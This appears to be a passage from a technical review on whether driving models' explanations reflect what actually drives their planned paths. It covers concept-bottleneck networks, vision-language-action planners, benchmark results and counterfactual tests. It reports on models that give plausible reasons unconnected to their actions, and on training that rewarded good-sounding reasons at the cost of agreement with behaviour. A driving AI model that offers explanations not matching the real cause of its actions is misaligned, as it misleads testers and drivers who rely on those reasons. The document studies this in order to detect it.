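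The published evidence consists of three cases on closed courses or private land. In two of them, Kenny and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the scene and watching whether the car behaved differently, which is the right kind of test. In the first case, however, the displayed concept came from a separate classifier whose output the planner doesn't use. They also dropped a fourth case because the concept did not cause the car's behaviour. A person in the driver's seat could not have told that explanation from a correct one.

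Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs in CW-Net on a simple racing game. The three concepts are "left", "right" and "straight", and exactly one of them applies in any frame. Rountree and colleagues swapped concept values between similar frames and measured how far the output moved. If Eⱼ is the size of the change that comes from concept j, its share of the effect is

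ρⱼ = Eⱼ / Σₖ Eₖ

They compared CW-Net with their own design, CCW-Net, in which absent concepts contribute nothing to the output. CCW-Net's training also adds penalties when absent concepts affect the action or when present ones don't account for it.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Share of the effect from the concept that applies | Error in copying the expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
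| CCW-Net without the extra penalties | 92.4% | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net | 92.6% | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

CW-Net identifies the correct concept nine times out of ten, but that concept accounts for only a third of the effect, the share expected if all three concepts contributed equally. A displayed concept's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it controls the car's behavior. In another experiment, Rountree and colleagues mislabeled the concepts in 10% of CCW-Net's training data. Concept accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, while the share of the effect from the concept that applied fell from 75.3% to 61.8%.

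CCW-Net gave clearer explanations than CW-Net, but its error in copying the expert's action was about 28 times as large, although both could complete the track. CW-Net steers precisely using only three concept scores, so those scores probably carry more information than their names describe. A score for "left" of 0.62 instead of 0.58 might encode how sharply to turn. In a real planner, a score labelled "pedestrian" could similarly carry information about the car's speed, and a shortcut could then pass through the bottleneck under a label that doesn't describe it.

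But the rule that absent concepts should have no effect is questionable for driving. In the racing game, a frame that is neither "left" nor "right" must be "straight", so a network can correctly steer by the two absent concepts. On a road, a driver sets off because the light is no longer red and nobody is on the crossing. A planner that used only the concepts present in the scene would need a separate concept, such as "crossing clear", for each absence like these.

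## Explanations in words from driving models that use language

Vision-language-action models can explain a planned path in a whole sentence, such as "slow down because someone is about to cross", whereas a planner with a concept bottleneck is limited to a fixed list of concept names. If such sentences gave the true reason for the path, testers could find shortcuts by reading them.

In Alpamayo-R1, a language model takes the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a reason, one word or fragment at a time. A second network then turns random noise, step by step, into the accelerations and curves that make up the path. It has access to the language model's internal record of the images, the motion and the reason. If o is the images and motion, c the reason and a the path, the two steps are

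c ~ p(c | o), a ~ p(a | c, o)

where ~ means "drawn from". The path can depend on o directly, so it doesn't have to depend on c at all. Basic training doesn't rule this out, because the model learns its reasons from written labels and its paths from human driving, and it can do well at both without linking them. On an empty road, a policy that copies its own speed could write "keep speed because the road is clear", and both the sentence and the path would match the training data.

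The link between a model's text and the path it plans can be even weaker. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce both from the same visual features, without using the text to plan the path.

### Plausible answers without images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such answers depend on the images at all. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames. They tested 12 vision-language models, including two built for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins, on normal images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black images. The language model GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100.

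| Model | Predicting others: normal | Damaged | Black | Planning: normal | Damaged | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| DriveLM | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| Dolphins | 32.7 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 52.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 |

GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on these open-ended questions when it was given no images. Planning questions are easy to answer without images because advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any scene. The questions also give clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the image. In the original data, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next move were "going straight", so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them.

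The models differed in how much they relied on the images. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with images and 59.5% without, but the large Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. When the question mentioned the damage, some models also responded that they couldn't tell. These models are now old, and the test measured question answering rather than driving. But it shows that a sensible, highly graded answer doesn't prove that the model used the scene.

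### Training reasons and paths to agree

NVIDIA tried to make the reasons more useful by tying them to specific decisions. In *Alpamayo-R1*, its researchers complain that earlier driving explanations were often vague, and that some cited events from later in the video, which the driver could not have known about. Their labelling procedure, called Chain of Causation, is designed to prevent this:

1. Find a moment about half a second before the car changes what it is doing.
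2. List the things in the preceding two seconds that may have influenced the driver.
3. Watch the next six seconds, then choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list.
4. Write a sentence that explains the decision using only the listed causes.

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People labelled some of them, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. GPT-5 also graded the results, and scored the causal links 132.8% higher than those in free-form explanations. It is questionable to have GPT-5 grade the kind of labels it writes, though its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the labels are an observer's guesses about why a human driver acted, so they contain no information about why the network outputs a path.

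Training on these reasons improved driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six planned paths had an error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%, while the difference in close encounters (3% and 4%) was within the margin of error. Training on the reasons may have helped by teaching the network better visual features, in which case the sentence it writes while driving needn't affect the path.

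A further stage of training gave the model rewards for its own outputs. One reward came from a language model that graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the label. For another, a program compared the behaviour described in the reason with the planned path, and gave 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Grade of reasons | Agreement of reason and path | Path error | Close encounters |
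|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| The same, with reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same, with reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons improved its explanations but made them agree less with its actions. This drop in agreement would not have been visible from the explanations alone. Rewarding agreement corrected it and also reduced the path error.

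But the program checks only the behaviour, not its cause. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and the path slows down, the model gets the full reward, even if the path slows only because the car was already braking.

### Does the reason change the path?

A driving model's stated reason may agree with its planned path because the reason influences the path, or because the same inputs determine both. Researchers can tell which by changing only the reason and checking whether the path changes.

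*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that agreement and influence do not always occur together. ORION, a driving model that answers several questions about the scene before planning, had high agreement, but its reasoning had no causal effect on its actions. The paper that introduced it, *ORION* (2025), had relied on selected examples when it described the model's path as following its reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 had low agreement, but its reasoning did affect its actions.

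Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons that four models gave. They measured how far each edit moved the path, then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the average difference in metres. ORION's results come from nuScenes scenes, and the other three models' results come from 349 recorded driving events.

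| Model | Reason deleted | Replaced with filler | Decision changed | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning, but its largest response was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly coupled. The comparison with blanked cameras is harsh, since changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a path by a metre or so at most, while blanking the cameras could move it much further.

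Removing Alpamayo-1.5's reason moved the path barely more than rephrasing it did. A wrong reason can push the path off course, but the model's own reason seems to add little to what the images and motion already determine.

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 recorded events, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, which may determine both its reason and its path. That would explain why they usually agree even though changing the reason has little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's score may be unfairly low, because a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right counts as a contradiction.

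Comparing the two Alpamayo models gives a hint of what reward training does. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 had this training and the released Alpamayo-R1 did not. Alpamayo-1.5's path responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but the model was no better at going in the direction it had stated.

Other evidence is less direct. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.1) across 13 models between accuracy on causal questions and path error. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and its path didn't change, but they tested only one scene. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without reasoning. As Manalu and colleagues summarise it, planning stayed strong without reasoning or images but got worse without the accompanying text inputs.

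*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo R1's images in eight ways across 1,996 clips. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the stated reason changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A changed reason could therefore warn that the path has shifted, but severe image damage may alter the reason and the path separately. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether the reason and the path agree while the car is driving, but a policy that copies its speed and writes a matching sentence would pass that check.

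### "What if" reasoning in accident videos

Some developers train models to consider what would have happened if something in the scene had been different, hoping to teach them about causes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether this works or the extra text just becomes another shortcut.

Oh and Lee used 8,005 driving videos, some with accidents and some without. A large vision-language model wrote the labels, and people who checked 100 of them found 86 usable. They trained each of five small models twice. One version described the scene and then chose "stop", "decelerate" or "keep". The other first wrote a "what if" question and answer, for example that there would have been no collision if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

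The table shows the percentage of correct decisions without and with this step. The last column is calculated from the other three, using the make-up of the test set (half "keep" and a quarter each of the others).

| Model | Stop | Decelerate | Keep | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 29.2 → 24.9 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 51.4 → 46.4 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 51.6 → 52.6 |
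| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 25.4 → 27.4 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 48.5 → 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 38.2 → 36.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 44.6 → 43.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 45.8 → 41.9 |

The "what if" step made the models more cautious but not consistently more accurate. Always answering "keep" would score 50%, and no model did much better. The shift toward caution persisted when Oh and Lee trained two of the models further with rewards.

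To see whether the caution came from the scene, they masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. With the "what if" step, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the cause was masked, 54.6% when the irrelevant object was masked and 51.9% when the background was masked. Without the step, it changed its decision in about 46% of cases under each mask. Heat maps of the image regions behind each word also overlapped with the cause of the accident about equally with and without the step.

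Another test added text to videos of normal driving. Without added text, the Qwen model chose to stop or slow down in 25% of the videos, and in 69% when it used the "what if" step. With that step, text about hazards raised the rate to 72% and harmless text raised it to 79%, so alarming words alone don't explain the caution.

The "what if" training also changed the paths the model planned on OmniDrive, a separate dataset of ordinary driving. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the model did so 18.9% of the time without this training and 5.6% with it. Because most nuScenes driving is straight, a model that seldom moves sideways can still have a low average error, which its developers may attribute to better reasoning.

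Oh and Lee conclude that the "what if" text acts as a linguistic shortcut. Their evidence that the text changes decisions is strong, but their evidence that the models ignore causes is weaker. If a model changes its decision half the time when a patch of background disappears, its decisions may be unstable. Running the model again on the unaltered video would show how much its decisions vary when nothing is removed. These small models also did poorly at the task, so larger ones may behave differently.

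Oh and Lee tested no remedy. They suggest tying the text to visual evidence during training, or finding and suppressing language shortcuts directly.

### Checking a stated reason for copied speed

A stated reason can still help locate a fault. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object mentioned in a reason, the new reasons no longer mentioned it, so the text does respond to the scene. If a model writes that a pedestrian is crossing but plans to drive on, it has probably detected the pedestrian without using that information to plan its path. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that earlier tests of the ego-speed shortcut could not distinguish this fault from a failure to detect the hazard.

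But the model is unlikely to write "keep going because the car was already going". NVIDIA's categories of causes cover road users, traffic lights, signs, the road, lanes, the route and conditions such as weather. They don't include the car's own previous speed. A model trained on such labels could copy its previous speed without mentioning it, so a tester can't treat the lack of such an explanation as evidence that it doesn't.

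A false speed can also distort what a model says. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, vision-language models given a wrong value for the car's own speed did worse than random guessing on questions about its present and future speed. Even with the correct value, their estimates of another vehicle's speed followed the car's own speed more closely than that vehicle's. If a wrong speed influences both the stated reason and the planned path, the two may agree perfectly.

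Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the model writes "keep speed because the road is clear". To confirm a suspicion about this explanation, a tester has to change the speed, the stated reason and the scene separately.

| Change | Kept the same | If the path copies speed | If the path follows the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed input to 3 metres per second | Images and sentence | Stays near 3 | Speeds up towards 10 |
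| Replace the sentence with "stop for the pedestrian" | Images and speed | Hardly changes | Stops |
| Add a pedestrian to the images and let the model write a new sentence | Speed | Hardly changes, whatever the sentence | Stops if the sentence calls for it |

In the first test, the tester has to keep the original sentence fixed, because the false speed might otherwise change the sentence, which could then change the path. The tester should also alter the motion history to match the false speed. Successive camera images may still reveal the true speed, so the test is worth repeating in a simulator, with the car actually travelling at 3 metres per second on the same clear road. If the car stays at that speed while the model's output still gives the clear road as the reason, that reason can't explain the slow driving.
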